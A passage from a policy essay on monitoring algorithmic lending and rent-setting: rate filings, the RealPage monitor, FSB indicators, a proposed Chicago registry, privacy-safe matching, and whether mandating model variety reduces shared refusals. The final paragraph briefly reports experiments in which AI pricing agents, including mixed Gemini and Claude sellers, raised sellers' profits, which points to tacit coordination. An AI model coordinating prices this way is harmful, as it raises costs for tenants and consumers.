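Regulators can learn more about prices than about refusals from insurance rate filings. The filings show how an insurer calculates premiums and often which outside model it uses, so regulators could compare them to find out how many companies depend on the same wildfire model. The filings do not list the homes an insurer declined, and insurers often keep their rules for refusing customers confidential. A regulator would need to issue a separate order to get data on applications, non-renewals and the scores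 used to decide them.

The court-appointed monitor in the RealPage case can examine a rent-setting program, but only for a limited time and only to check that RealPage obeys its settlement. If a landlord switches to another vendor, the monitor no longer covers that landlord.

The FSB's 2025 report lists possible direct and indirect indicators for monitoring AI in finance. Its survey received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few respondents collected data on whether AI makes firms' decisions move together. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

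Many of the available measures, such as AI patents, job advertisements and business surveys, track AI adoption. They might show that more lenders are using AI, but not whether those lenders are refusing the same people. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began consulting on 12 proposed "sound practices" for senior managers adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). Good management within each firm would not reveal whether several firms are refusing the same people either.

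Rental markets have the weakest monitoring tools. *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank, proposes a public registry for Chicago. Landlords would report who owns their buildings, how much rents change and whether they use outside pricing software. Every quarter they would also report rents, discounts, move-in and move-out dates, and how long flats stay empty.

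Such a registry would give researchers the lists of software users that Calder-Wang and Kim had to compile themselves. With adoption dates and rents after discounts, researchers could measure much more quickly what happens when a landlord starts or stops using a program. But the proposed data don't cover rejected applicants, so the registry would need additional records to measure effects on access.

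The institute also wants the city to license software that uses competitors' private data. Independent auditors would examine the software every year for large portfolios and every two years for smaller firms, looking for recommendations that match across owners more closely than local conditions can explain. This test would catch some shared pricing, but it would also flag programs that share good forecasts without raising the average rent.

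### Privacy, trade secrets and published prices

An access monitor has to recognise the same person at several firms without exposing that person's finances. Replacing names with codes is not enough if anyone can reproduce the codes. If the codes are computed from US Social Security numbers, for example, a computer can quickly try every nine-digit number until it finds a match. Firms would need to compute the codes with a secret key, or use a cryptographic method that counts the people who appear in several firms' records without revealing who they are.

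If other lenders and landlords saw a list of people whom every monitored lender had refused, they might refuse those people as well. The law that creates the monitor should therefore forbid anyone to use its records in decisions about individuals, and published figures should leave out very small groups.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method makes trade secrets easier to protect because it needs a program's answers but not its code or training data. An outsider could still reconstruct a simple pricing rule from enough answers, so an inspector should keep the answers confidential. The Roosevelt Institute likewise proposes that auditors examine inputs and results, instead of source code being made public. Vendors would have weaker grounds for refusing such an inspection than for refusing to publish their programs.

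Publishing prices carries a different risk, because it can help sellers coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual producers actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard (1997) concluded that the figures had probably helped producers coordinate by letting them see each other's discounts.

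The proposed Chicago registry could have the same effect if it showed each building's current discounts and vacancies. The RealPage settlement is meant to keep competitors from sharing much of this information. The city could publish old figures averaged over many owners, and let regulators and approved researchers use the current details. Tenants would lose some information that helps them bargain, but they could still compare advertised rents.

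### Requiring different models

A regulator that found too much overlap could ask firms to use more varied models. Suppose the best available model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, and two others wrongly refuse 14% and 18%. If three lenders all use the best model, the same 10% of creditworthy applicants are refused by all three. If each lender uses a different model and the errors are independent, only about 0.25% are refused by all three.

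Variety among lenders' models hurts people who apply only once. If they choose a lender at random, their chance of being wrongly refused rises from 10% to 14%. Variety therefore helps people who apply to several lenders most. It is also optimistic to assume that lenders' errors are independent, because their models share so much data.

Giving rejected applicants a second opinion would not make the first decision less accurate. In the earlier lending example, one test approves 64 good borrowers and 4 bad ones out of 100 applicants. If a second, independent and equally accurate test reviews every refusal, it approves another 12.8 good borrowers and 3.2 bad ones on average. But the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 5.9% to 8.6%.

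The second test adds four good loans for every bad one, so it is profitable only if a default costs the lender less than four times what a good loan earns. Lenders might not adopt the test voluntarily, or might charge all borrowers more to cover the losses. A regulator would have to decide whether the extra access was worth that cost. Requiring the second test to use different data, such as rent payments, would probably help more than requiring a model from a different company.

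Variety among systems is even less certain to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues found that only some of the differences they tested did so. They did not test differences in instructions, training data or several other settings, and they leave open whether firms would deliberately choose similar systems to make coordination easier. A rule that only required landlords to use different vendors could raise rents, since mixing Gemini and Claude raised sellers' profits in Lee's experiments.
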